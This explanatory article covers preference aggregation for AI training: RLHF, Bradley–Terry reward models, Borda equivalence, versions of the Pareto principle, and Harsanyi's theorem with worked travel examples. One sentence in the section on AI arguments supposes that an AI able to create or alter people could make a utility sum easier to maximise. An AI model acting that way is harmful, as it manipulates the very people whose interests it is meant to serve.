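# Aggregating Stakeholder Preferences into AI Feedback: Weights, Merit and the Pareto Principle

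## How many people's judgements become one training signal

Preference aggregation in AI training means combining many people's judgements of a system's outputs into a single score for each output. Developers use these scores as a training signal, adjusting the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) described this as the main way the leading AI companies made their language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots) more capable and easier to control. It is now one of several stages of training.

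People disagree about what a good answer is, and an answer that suits one person may disadvantage another. Combining their judgements into a single score therefore means deciding, explicitly or implicitly, how much each person counts. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual views into collective decisions, goes back to Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France. One of its mildest standards, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that if everybody prefers one option to another, the preferred option should not rank lower. An option here is anything that people score or rank, such as a chatbot's reply, a plan or a policy. Some natural ways of weighting people fail even this standard.

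Suppose Ana and Ben are going on a trip together, and an AI assistant can propose plan X or plan Y. A person's utility is a number for how good a plan is for them. X gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben 2, while Y gives Ana 11 and Ben 3. Both do better under Y, so an assistant whose training score ranked X above Y would steer them to the plan they both like less.

### From comparisons to a trained system

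Developers usually turn many people's judgements into one training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which scores each output. Finally, they optimise the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

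The preferences come from annotators, people who compare or rate outputs to produce training data. An annotator typically sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. To get from such picks to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model for pairwise comparisons. If r(y) is the score of reply y, the model sets the chance that y beats z at

P(y beats z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

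Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. For each comparison in the data, with y the chosen reply and z the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen reply two points above the other, and about 2.13 when it scores it two points below. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

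The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. In the last step, the system generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the system (called the "policy") to make higher-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original policy, because the reward is only a proxy for what people want and hard optimisation exploits its errors. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

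### What the fit does when people disagree

The method assumes that each reply has one true score and that human choices reflect it with some noise. If 60% of annotators pick y over z, the data look the same whether each annotator wavers or 60% firmly like y and 40% firmly dislike it. It is therefore unclear what the fitted score represents when the population is divided.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an exact answer for an idealised case. It assumes a finite number of options, unlimited data, and that every pair of options comes up equally often. The reward model may give any option any score, with a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. Under these conditions, the fitted scores rank the options exactly as the Borda count does. This voting rule gives an option one point from each voter for every option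 that the voter ranks below it, which is the same as counting all the pairwise contests the option wins (Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*).

The proof is short. Let p(a,b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b. At the best fit, the slope of the total loss with respect to each score r(a) is zero, which (leaving the penalty aside) gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a,b), summing over all b other than a.

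The right side is a's total wins. The left side is the total that the fitted scores predict, and it is larger for options with higher scores. If r(a) > r(c), then a has a higher predicted win rate than c against any third option, and a's predicted win rate against c is above one half. So an option with a higher score always has more wins. The penalty adds a term that also grows with r(a), so it doesn't change the order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the result for a finite set of options and argues from the same condition on the slope.

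A case with three options, taken from Conitzer and colleagues, shows it at work. Twenty-three people rank A, B and C:

| Number of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all of them. C has 25 wins in total, B has 24 and A has 20. Fitting the Bradley–Terry loss to the pairwise vote shares gives scores in the same order, roughly 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A (centred on zero). Because each option gets only one score, the fit cannot represent the cycle, and it implies that A beats B only 44% of the time, although 12 of the 23 people prefer A.

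Other reasonable rules would have resolved the disagreement differently. Conitzer and colleagues show that, on these same ballots, instant-runoff voting puts A first, while ranked pairs puts B first. A developer who minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is also choosing a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

That rule also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on their feedback removes the information. If 80 users each gain 1 unit of utility from the omission and 20 users each lose 10, the omission wins 80 to 20 in comparisons but reduces total utility by 120 units. Least-squares regression on numerical ratings would have recovered the average utility, provided the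 ratings reported utilities on a common scale.

### An AI judge in place of the annotators

A language model can also supply the judgements. In Constitutional AI, which Conitzer and colleagues describe, people write a list of principles, and a separate model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two candidate replies. The model's probabilities of choosing each reply as the better one become training data for the reward model. Human disagreement then shifts from judging replies to deciding who writes the principles.

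So far the AI judge gives one verdict per pair, without considering any particular person. A developer can also instruct it to estimate how well an output serves each stakeholder, meaning anyone whose interests the output affects, whether or not they give feedback. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a general framework that covers this approach. It treats an AI system as a social choice function f, which takes an input X and the stated preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of n stakeholders and returns an outcome Y. The preferences may be a few sentences in ordinary language. An evaluation function can then turn them into a utility for each outcome and each stakeholder.

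For the trip, the judge would read plan X and return 10 for Ana and 2 for Ben. A formula combines the numbers, most simply a weighted sum:

R(plan) = w(Ana) · u(Ana, plan) + w(Ben) · u(Ben, plan).

This approach can include those who never label anything, such as small children and animals, for whom Conitzer and colleagues suggest dedicated representatives. It also preserves differences of degree that are lost in simple comparisons. However, every utility is now a model's estimate, and a 3 for Ben means the same as a 3 for Ana only if the judge uses one scale for both.

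### Open weights and silent weights

The weighted sum has an explicit coefficient for each person, which anyone who reads the formula can dispute. Developers sometimes use explicit weights in data labelling too, giving more weight to annotators they estimate to be more reliable. Social choice theorists call a rule anonymous if swapping people's identities never changes the result, which rules out unequal weights. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that AI systems should have to be anonymous in this sense, since a system may affect some stakeholders far more than others. They would let the weights differ and have the public decide them democratically.

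Ordinary comparison data weights people implicitly, because the share p(a,b) is an average over whoever labelled that pair. If 80% of the labels come from high-income users, that group has a weight of 0.8. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how this differs from an election. In the textbook setting, a fixed group of voters ranks every candidate on a fixed list. Annotators may not represent the population, they see small samples from an endless space of prompts and replies, and nothing guarantees which annotator sees which pair. RLHF also has to produce a function that can score new replies, rather than pick a winner, and researchers have mostly judged that function by how well it generalises.

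The fitted scores also depend on how often each pair comes up. If the developers ask the same 23 people about B and C twice as often as about the other pairs, the 13-to-10 majority for B over C counts double in the loss, and the scores become roughly 0.12 for B, 0.05 for C and −0.17 for A. B has overtaken C, although nobody's opinion has changed. This switch happens once the pair comes up more than four thirds as often as the others. Stanford's *Aggregation* warns that this can happen in practice, since annotation pipelines may oversample long or controversial replies.

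### Versions of the Pareto principle

Pareto's idea comes in several strengths. For two options x and y:

- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers y to x, the aggregate ranks y above x.
- **Strong Pareto:** if nobody prefers x to y and someone strictly prefers y, the aggregate ranks y above x.
- **Pareto indifference:** if everyone is indifferent between x and y, the aggregate ranks them equal.

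Ana and Ben both gain from Y, so weak Pareto is enough to rank Y above X. If Y had given Ana 11 and left Ben at 2, weak Pareto would not rank the pair, but strong Pareto would still favour Y. If two different itineraries both gave Ana 10 and Ben 2, they would tie under Pareto indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* includes indifference in strong Pareto by requiring society to rank y at least as high as x whenever everyone finds y at least as good. When everyone finds the two equally good, this requirement applies in both directions, so they tie.

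Dai and Fleisig apply the idea to reward models. They require that if every person in the population scores a above b by more than some margin ε, the reward model must also score a above b by more than ε. The condition also covers replies and people absent from the training data. When ε is zero, it amounts to weak Pareto for scores. When ε is positive, it requires the much stronger assumption that people's scores and the model's score share a unit.

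In the idealised case, the Bradley–Terry fit respects weak Pareto, provided that the same mix of people labels every pair. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who ranks b above a third option c also ranks a above c. So a does at least as well as b against every other option and wins every direct comparison with b, which gives it more wins in total.

This argument no longer holds when different people label different pairs. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing among four hotels, K, L, M and N. Ana ranks them M, N, K, L, and Ben ranks them K, L, M, N, so both prefer K to L. Ana labels the pairs K–M and K–N, and K loses both. Ben labels L–M and L–N, and L wins both. Ana and Ben agree on the remaining pairs, K–L and M–N, so it doesn't matter who labels them. K ends with one win and L with two, so the fitted reward model scores L above K, even though both people who supplied the data prefer K.

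Everyone labels carefully and honestly, and each person labels two of the contested pairs. The problem arises because only Ana's judgements count when K is compared with its rivals, and only Ben's count when L is. Restricting the scores to a linear function of an output's features can also make them contradict a unanimous preference, even when the labelling is spread equally across people.

### Ranking, choosing and judging in advance

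The definitions above concern rankings, but Bachmann and colleagues state Pareto efficiency as a condition on choice: if nobody prefers outcome Y₂ to another available outcome Y₁, and someone strictly prefers Y₁, the system should not select Y₂. A system can meet this condition even when its reward model ranks some outcomes wrongly. Suppose the model ranks a third plan Z first, X second and Y third, with X and Y in the wrong order. If the system always proposes Z, and no available plan is better than Z for one traveller without being worse for the other, its choice is efficient despite the error. But training compares whatever replies the system happens to generate, so in a batch without Z, the scores push the system towards X and away from Y. A ranking that satisfies the Pareto condition does not ensure efficient choices either, because language models pick their replies partly at random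 and sometimes produce the lower-scoring one.

Checking every pair of possible outputs is impractical, so Bachmann and colleagues propose two tests that avoid it. In the first, the tester samples alternatives to the system's output and counts how often one dominates it. This test depends on drawing the right alternatives, so finding none that dominates is weak evidence of efficiency. In the second, the tester compares the system's output with the output it gives when it ignores the stakeholders' stated preferences. If everyone prefers the output that ignores their preferences, collecting them has made things worse.

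It also matters when people judge. An ex ante judgement comes before an uncertain event, and an ex post judgement comes after the result is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two men who both want to fight a duel because each overrates his chances. Suppose each man values winning at 10, losing at −30 and staying at home at 0. A man who gives himself a 90% chance of winning expects a gain of 6. But fighting is better than staying at home only if his chance is above 75%, which cannot be true of both men. Their agreement beforehand is real, but it rests on beliefs that cannot both be right, and afterwards at least one man will wish he had stayed at home. Annotators often judge ex ante too. Someone comparing two travel plans does not know whether the ferry will run, and a unanimous vote for the ferry may reflect several incompatible guesses.

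Pareto efficiency also doesn't guarantee fairness. A plan that gives Ana 20 and Ben 0 is efficient compared with X and Y, because moving to either would leave Ana worse off. Bachmann and colleagues point out that an outcome that is ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for all the others can satisfy the axiom. Any version of the principle favours the move from X to Y, but even that move leaves Ben as far behind Ana as before.

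### Arrow's theorem and comparable utilities

Weak Pareto is one of five conditions in the field's best-known result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. The other four require the rule to accept every possible set of individual rankings, to always return a complete and consistent ranking, to rank any two options using only how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives), and not to let any single person's preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for aggregating rankings meets all five. The Borda count violates independence. If two of the four people who rank C, A, B in the table of 23 people swap A and B, B's total rises from 24 to 26 and passes C's, which stays at 25, even though nobody has changed how they rank B against C.

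Arrow worked with rankings alone. Utilities contain more information, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if differences between each person's utilities are meaningful but there is no common scale across people. Without a common scale, the plan with the highest total can depend on the units chosen for each person. X gives Ana 10 and Ben 2, while a plan V gives Ana 7 and Ben 4, so X wins by 12 to 11. If Ben's scale has no fixed relation to Ana's, we can multiply his numbers by ten without changing either traveller's preferences, and V then wins by 47 to 30.

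The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that comparing welfare between people removes the obstacle, and that different kinds of comparability allow different rules. If a unit of gain means the same for everyone, one can add utilities, as utilitarians do. If levels are comparable, one can rank options by how the worst-off person fares, which favours V over X because Ben has 4 there. Giving extra weight to gains at low levels of welfare requires a fully common scale with a meaningful zero. Reward models do not provide any of this comparability automatically. Separate Bradley–Terry fits for Ana and Ben would leave each person's zero arbitrary and spread the scores further apart for whichever of them chooses more consistently, so adding the two scores would favour that person.

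For X against Y, however, much less is needed. Ben gains from Y on any scale that respects his own ranking, and so does Ana. Give them any positive weights that stay the same for both plans, and the weighted sum rises by

w(Ana) · (11 − 10) + w(Ben) · (3 − 2) = w(Ana) + w(Ben),

which is above zero. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem gives conditions under which the Pareto principle leads to just this weighted-sum form. The zero points drop out as well. Add 5 to both of Ben's utilities and the difference between the plans is unchanged, since w(Ben) · 5 appears on both sides and cancels. It cancels only because w(Ben) is the same number under X as under Y.

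## Fixed weights and Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Positive weights that stay the same for every option (fixed weights) are enough to satisfy the Pareto principle, but other rules also satisfy it when each option's result is certain. For example, multiplying Ana's and Ben's utilities puts plan Y above plan X, by 33 to 20, and so does adding their square roots. In the early 1950s, economists who followed Abram Bergson held that one could choose the form of such a rule freely, according to one's values. John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) starts from that position, then shows that most of this freedom disappears once options involve chance. Mongin and Pivato (2016) recount that his idea was to build social welfare out of the theory of decisions under risk that von Neumann and Morgenstern had recently developed.

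AI training always involves chance. A language model that picks its replies partly at random is in effect a lottery over replies, and reinforcement learning raises the lottery's average score.

### The premises and the conclusion

The theorem compares lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. Its first premise is that each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four:

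- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Independence:** if p is better than q, it stays better after we mix both with the same chance of a third lottery.
- **Continuity:** if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.

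Someone who obeys these axioms ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. We can infer these utilities from the person's choices. If Ana is indifferent between a certain mountain trip and a lottery with a 70% chance of her favourite trip and a 30% chance of her least favourite, the mountain trip has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 (least favourite) to 1 (favourite). The endpoints are arbitrary, so we can multiply all her utilities by the same positive number or add the same constant to each without changing the preferences they represent.

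The second premise is that the aggregate ranking obeys the same axioms and therefore has a utility function U of its own. The third is that it respects some version of the Pareto principle for lotteries. It then follows that, for every outcome x,

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

where the weights a₁, …, aₙ and the constant b do not depend on x.

The signs of the weights depend on the version of Pareto, as Pivato sets out in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*:

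| Version of Pareto | What it requires of the aggregate | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | A tie whenever everyone is indifferent | Any real numbers |
| Semistrong Pareto | p at least as high as q whenever everyone finds p at least as good | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and p above q if someone also strictly prefers p | Positive |

Harsanyi used the indifference version, which is weak enough to allow negative weights. For example, the aggregate "Ana's utility minus twice Ben's" satisfies it, yet scores X at 6 and Y at 5, although both travellers prefer Y. An aggregate equal to Ana's utility satisfies semistrong Pareto but not strong Pareto, because a gain for Ben alone does not raise its score. The weights are unique up to a common factor if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

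Weak Pareto is not in the table, but with one more assumption it also gives weights of zero or more. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that there is some pair, C and D, for which everyone prefers C to D. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.) If everyone is indifferent between A and B, then everyone prefers A mixed with a small chance of C to B mixed with the same chance of D, so the aggregate must rank the first mixture higher. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity B cannot rank above A. Swapping A and B shows that A cannot rank above B either, so they tie. The same argument, without the swap, works when everyone finds A at least as good as B, which gives semistrong Pareto and hence weights of zero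 or more.

### A picture of the proof

With two people, the proof can be drawn on a graph. Each switch from one lottery to another is a point, with Ana's gain in expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. A switch that changes neither person's expected utility is at the origin, and reversing a switch moves its point to the opposite side of the origin. We assume the lotteries are varied enough that there are points in every direction from the origin.

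Two switches with the same gains for each person must change the aggregate by the same amount, whichever lotteries they start from. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to make the first switch or reverse the second. Neither person gains or loses anything in expectation, so by Pareto indifference the aggregate cannot change either.

The switches that lower the aggregate form a convex set on the map. A coin toss between two of them also lowers the aggregate, so the straight line joining their points stays inside the set. Semistrong Pareto keeps this set out of the north-east quarter, where neither person loses. That quarter is also convex, so by the separating-hyperplane theorem a straight line can divide it from the set. The line has to run through the origin, because mixing a switch that lowers the aggregate with a large chance of no change brings its point as close to the origin as we like.

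The line has the equation a · (Ana's gain) + b · (Ben's gain) = 0. Neither a nor b is negative, since the whole north-east quarter, where both gain, lies on one side. Switches on the line leave the aggregate U unchanged, and because U is an expected utility, its change is proportional to the distance from the line. So U is the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities weighted by a and b, suitably scaled, plus a constant. If the weights changed with the option, the line's slope would have to depend on where the switch began.

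Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach the same sum without geometry. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person faces the same odds in both lotteries, so the two lotteries must be equally good overall. If the outcome where both get coconuts has a value of zero, then the value of Ann getting an apple and Bob a strawberry equals the value of Ann getting an apple and Bob a coconut plus the value of Ann getting a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

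### A lottery that both people prefer

Suppose Ana and Ben can take a coastal trip worth 4 to each, or toss a coin to choose between Ana's favourite city (worth 9 to Ana and 0 to Ben) and Ben's (worth 0 to Ana and 9 to Ben). Each expects 4.5 from the toss, so both prefer it to the coast.

Adding the square roots of the travellers' utilities gives more weight to gains for whoever is badly off. This aggregate scores the coast at 2 + 2 = 4 and either city at 3 + 0 = 3. The toss averages 3, so the aggregate ranks it below the coast even though both travellers prefer the toss. A rule based only on the worst-off person's utility also favours the coast, by 4 to 0. When results are certain, neither rule ranks a plan above one that everyone prefers, so the conflict appears only with risk.

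The aggregate could instead add the square roots of the *expected* utilities. The toss then scores √4.5 + √4.5, or about 4.24, which is more than the coast scores. But either city on its own still scores 3, so the toss's score can't be an average of the two cities' scores. This version respects unanimity but breaks the second premise.

Reinforcement learning on a scalar reward scores each reply and then averages the scores, as in the first procedure. With a square-root reward, it would train an assistant to propose the coast every time, even though both users would prefer one that picks between the cities at random.

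### Whose weights, and on what scale?

The premises don't require equal weights. A developer can give an expert twice the weight of others and still satisfy strong Pareto, provided the expert has that weight for every option. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that equality between persons can be added as a further assumption, although Harsanyi thought this unnecessary. He had a separate argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer chooses as if they had an equal chance of being each member of society.

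The theorem also applies to only one set of preferences at a time. Brandl and Brandt (2017) note in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that the weights may therefore depend on what people prefer. If Ana changes her mind about ferries, her weight could change too. Preventing this requires further axioms that link different sets of preferences, and Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem in a framework that allows such axioms.

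Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, consider changes in the group's membership. They require that if two separate groups each rank one option above another, the combined group does too. Given some minimal agreement, and views that differ along more than one dimension, each person then has one positive weight that is the same in every group. If views differ along only one dimension, a person's relative weight can depend on the group. In their example, three people's views lie on a single line. The first and second count equally as a pair, and so do the second and third, but the first counts five thirds as much as the third when those two are paired.

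Even equal weights settle little until someone fixes the units of each person's utility, because the units can decide which plan has the highest total. Relative utilitarianism does this by rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and then adding them. Brandl and Brandt credit Dhillon and Mertens (1999) with showing which axioms single out this rule. Rescaling can change the winner:

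| Trip | Ana | Ben | Sum | Ana rescaled | Ben rescaled | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 4 | **14** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coast | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0.6 | 1 | **1.6** |
| Hills | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ben's utilities span 2 units and Ana's span 10, so rescaling makes each of his original units count five times as much as hers. If the original numbers were on a common scale, rescaling ignores the fact that Ben doesn't much mind where they go. If they weren't, Ana had more influence on the original sum only because her numbers were more spread out. The rescaled weights also depend on the worst and best options available. Without the hills, the city and the coast would tie with a total of 1 each.

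In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing people's utilities directly, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If both travellers can just notice a difference of one unit, then moving from the city to the coast means Ana loses four increments and Ben gains two, so the city ranks higher. If Ben can instead notice a quarter of a unit, he gains eight increments and the coast ranks higher. This approach doesn't depend on which options are on the menu, but it needs measurements that comparison data cannot provide.

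Another option is to fix the values of two reference outcomes that everyone ranks in the same order. Setting the hills at 0 and the coast at 1 for both travellers makes the coast win again, by 2 to about 0.67. All of these choices satisfy Pareto because they leave the weights positive, but they can affect which outcome wins when people disagree, as they usually do.

A sum of utilities also ignores how equally utility is shared. It does favour sharing money if each person gets less utility from each extra dollar. But it ranks the city that gives Ana 9 and Ben 0 above a coast that gives each of them 4, because the totals are 9 and 8. Anyone who thinks that ranking is wrong has to reject one of the theorem's premises.

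### Does a fair lottery matter in itself?

The economist Peter Diamond objected to Independence in 1967. Suppose there is one seat left on a boat, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and Ana and Ben have equal claims. Giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, so the expected-utility axioms imply that tossing a coin for it is just as good as either. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both of them a chance. Independence may be sound for one person's choices but wrong for judgements about several people, because the winner's gain does not compensate the loser.

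The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ana gets the seat after a fair toss" differs from "Ana gets the seat because somebody favoured her", and if the first is better, a sum can reflect that without breaking any axiom. This works well if Ben minds being passed over, because the difference then shows up in his utility. If neither of them cares how the seat was allocated, the extra value of fairness isn't part of anyone's utility, and counting it violates Pareto indifference. Diamond's defenders also face a regress. If the toss is better than handing Ana the seat, it seems to be better even after the coin has come up for Ana, which would call for another toss. To stop the regress, they have to let the present decision depend on the chance Ben has already had, which seems reasonable.

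A reward model that scores each reply separately cannot use the fuller description. A reply's text is the same whether the system chose it by lottery or gives it every time, so its score cannot include credit for a fair lottery.

### Does the sum measure welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but disputed what it shows. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Sen argued that Harsanyi's theorems are hardly relevant to social ethics. Expected-utility numbers represent choices among lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is.

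Suppose everyone is cautious and chooses among lotteries as if maximising the expected value of √W, where W is their own welfare. An option that gives Ana 100 units of welfare and Ben none has a utility sum of 10. Another that gives them 36 each has a sum of 12, so it ranks higher, although total welfare is only 72. The aggregate is a weighted sum of utilities, as Harsanyi proved it must be, but it gives priority to people with less welfare, so a utilitarian who wants to maximise total welfare would reject it.

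Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that this assumes a scale for welfare that nobody had established. She argues that before decision theory, utilitarians used words such as "well-being" without settling how to compare the sizes of different gains. Harsanyi proposed a way to compare them and then asked whether utilitarianism, understood in that way, is true. On her view, the dispute is largely about the meaning of a word. Mongin claimed that his version of the theorem answers at least one of Sen's major objections but leaves several questions of interpretation open.

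Greaves's reply seems right about the history, but it helps less when an AI judge supplies the numbers. Prompting for a rating from 0 to 100 creates a new scale, and whether it matches people's choices under risk is an empirical question. The judge might, for example, report W for the same cautious travellers. Both would choose a certain trip rated 36 for each of them over a coin toss between a trip rated 100 for both and one rated 0 for both, since √36 is 6 and the average of √100 and √0 is 5. Adding the ratings gives 72 for the certain trip and an average of 100 for the toss. The aggregate therefore contradicts a unanimous preference even though the weights are fixed and equal, because it adds W rather than √W.

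### The theorem in arguments about AI

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI that aggregates preferences in any way other than a weighted sum can make a choice that is bad for every member of the population. The post raises the question of whether an extra term for equality is worth the risk of a decision that everyone opposes. It also responds to the worry about "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from resources than anyone else does, by giving them a small weight. That response is consistent with the theorem, but it relies entirely on the choice of weights, which the theorem leaves open.

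One commenter asked why a *possible* violation of unanimity should be decisive when nobody had shown how often it would happen or how much harm it would do. The reply was that one could always add a rule to pick whatever is best for everyone, which would be hard to oppose, but that the system would then no longer maximise expected utility. The post assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. If an AI could create or alter people, it could make the sum easier to maximise.

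Another commenter adapted Diamond's example to bargaining. One party gains 1 unit if most of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gains 1 if it becomes staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither worse off than fighting must prefer a 50–50 lottery to either certain outcome, because either certain outcome leaves one party with nothing. No expected-utility maximiser can have that preference. The parties could toss a coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser for the winner, but the commenter objected that this machine would not represent their joint preferences.

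Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the framework more broadly. They argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, that aggregated preferences may not track welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that each AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. If they are right, the second premise can be rejected for AI in general, but it is much harder to reject for a system whose developers have already chosen to train it on the average of a scalar reward.

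The premise about individuals is weaker still. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people systematically violate Independence. They also note that under a more general theory of preference, without Independence or transitivity, Pareto indifference no longer requires the aggregate to be a weighted sum. Defenders of the theorem can apply it to idealised preferences instead, but then someone has to decide what those preferences are.

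### When unanimity holds only approximately

Learned reward models will not satisfy any axiom exactly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, a paper first circulated in 2025, asks what remains of the theorem if the aggregate may override unanimity by a limited amount. The relaxed condition is

if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every person i, then U(x) ≥ U(y) − ε.

Nascimento proves that this holds exactly when U lies within ε/2 of some weighted sum with nonnegative weights. The bound is ε/2 rather than ε because, if the gap between U and a weighted sum varies by at most ε across all options, adding a suitable constant to the sum keeps the gap within ε/2 of zero. With finitely many outcomes, the distance from U to the nearest weighted sum equals half the largest violation.

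The square-root aggregate shows how this works. Keep the coast and the two cities from the coin-toss example, and add staying at home, worth 0 to both. The largest violation sets the coast against a lottery with a 4/9 chance of each city and a 1/9 chance of staying at home. Each traveller expects 4 either way, but the aggregate scores the coast at 4 and the lottery at about 2.67, a gap of 1.33. The nearest weighted sum is (Ana + Ben)/3 + 2/3, and it misses every outcome's score by 0.67:

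| Outcome | Square-root score | Nearest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Coast (4, 4) | 4 | 3.33 |
| Either city (9 and 0) | 3 | 3.67 |
| Home (0, 0) | 0 | 0.67 |

The two columns rank the coast and the cities in opposite orders. A small distance limits how far the scores can differ, but options with close scores can still be ranked differently. The size of ε is also meaningful only relative to the aggregate's range of scores, because any aggregate passes once ε is as large as that range.

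Positive weights guarantee little here, because an aggregate that copies Ana and ignores Ben can satisfy the relaxed version of strong Pareto for every ε above zero. It does so by lying close to a sum that gives Ben a tiny positive weight. Nascimento also considers requiring the aggregate to follow unanimity only when each person's gain reaches some threshold, which resembles the margin that Dai and Fleisig proposed for reward models. With finitely many outcomes, U is again close to a weighted sum. But the bound on the difference adds up the thresholds multiplied by the weights, which again raises the problem of comparing one person's units with another's.

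The results so far keep the expected-utility axioms and relax only Pareto. For cases where Independence fails, Nascimento cites David McCarthy and colleagues (2020), who showed that a sufficiently smooth social ranking can still resemble a weighted sum for small changes around a given point. The rule that adds square roots of expected utilities is an example. If Ana and Ben both have an expected utility of 4, a small gain counts equally for either of them, but if Ana's is 9 and Ben's is 1, it counts three times as much for Ben.

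## Why weights that depend on the option can override unanimity

Suppose the developer gives more say to whichever traveller knows the destination better. Ana has walked in X's mountains for years and Ben grew up on Y's coast, so the weights are 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben at X, and 0.1 and 0.9 at Y. These are option-dependent weights: they change with the option being scored. The score of an option x is now

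S(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) · uᵢ(x), summing over every person i.

X scores 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 2 = 9.2, and Y scores 0.1 · 11 + 0.9 · 3 = 3.8. X wins, although both travellers prefer Y and the weights add up to one for each option.

Each score makes sense on its own as a measure of how good the plan seems to the person who knows most about it. Comparing the scores causes the problem, because X's is mostly Ana's 10 and Y's is mostly Ben's 3. The comparison is then largely between Ana's enjoyment of one trip and Ben's enjoyment of another, and neither traveller's preference between the plans has much influence on the result.

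### Splitting the difference between two scores

Adding and subtracting Σ wᵢ(y) · uᵢ(x) splits the difference between any two scores into two sums:

S(y) − S(x) = Σ wᵢ(y) · (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)) + Σ (wᵢ(y) − wᵢ(x)) · uᵢ(x).

The first sum is the gain, which adds up each person's change in utility multiplied by their weight at y. If everyone prefers y, the gain is positive as long as no weight at y is negative and at least one is above zero. The second sum is the reweighting term, the part of the difference that comes from the change in weights. It can be positive or negative, and it is zero when the weights are fixed.

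| | Gain | Reweighting term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 | −0.8 · 10 = −8 | −7.9 |
| Ben | 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 | 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Both | 1 | −6.4 | −5.4 |

One could also value the gains at X's weights and the change of weights at Y's utilities. Here that gives the same two numbers, because both travellers gain the same amount. If Y gave Ben 6 instead of 3, the first method would give a gain of 3.7 and a reweighting term of −6.4, while this one would give 1.3 and −4, both adding up to −2.7. So how much of a score difference is due to the weights depends on the method, although the total is the same either way.

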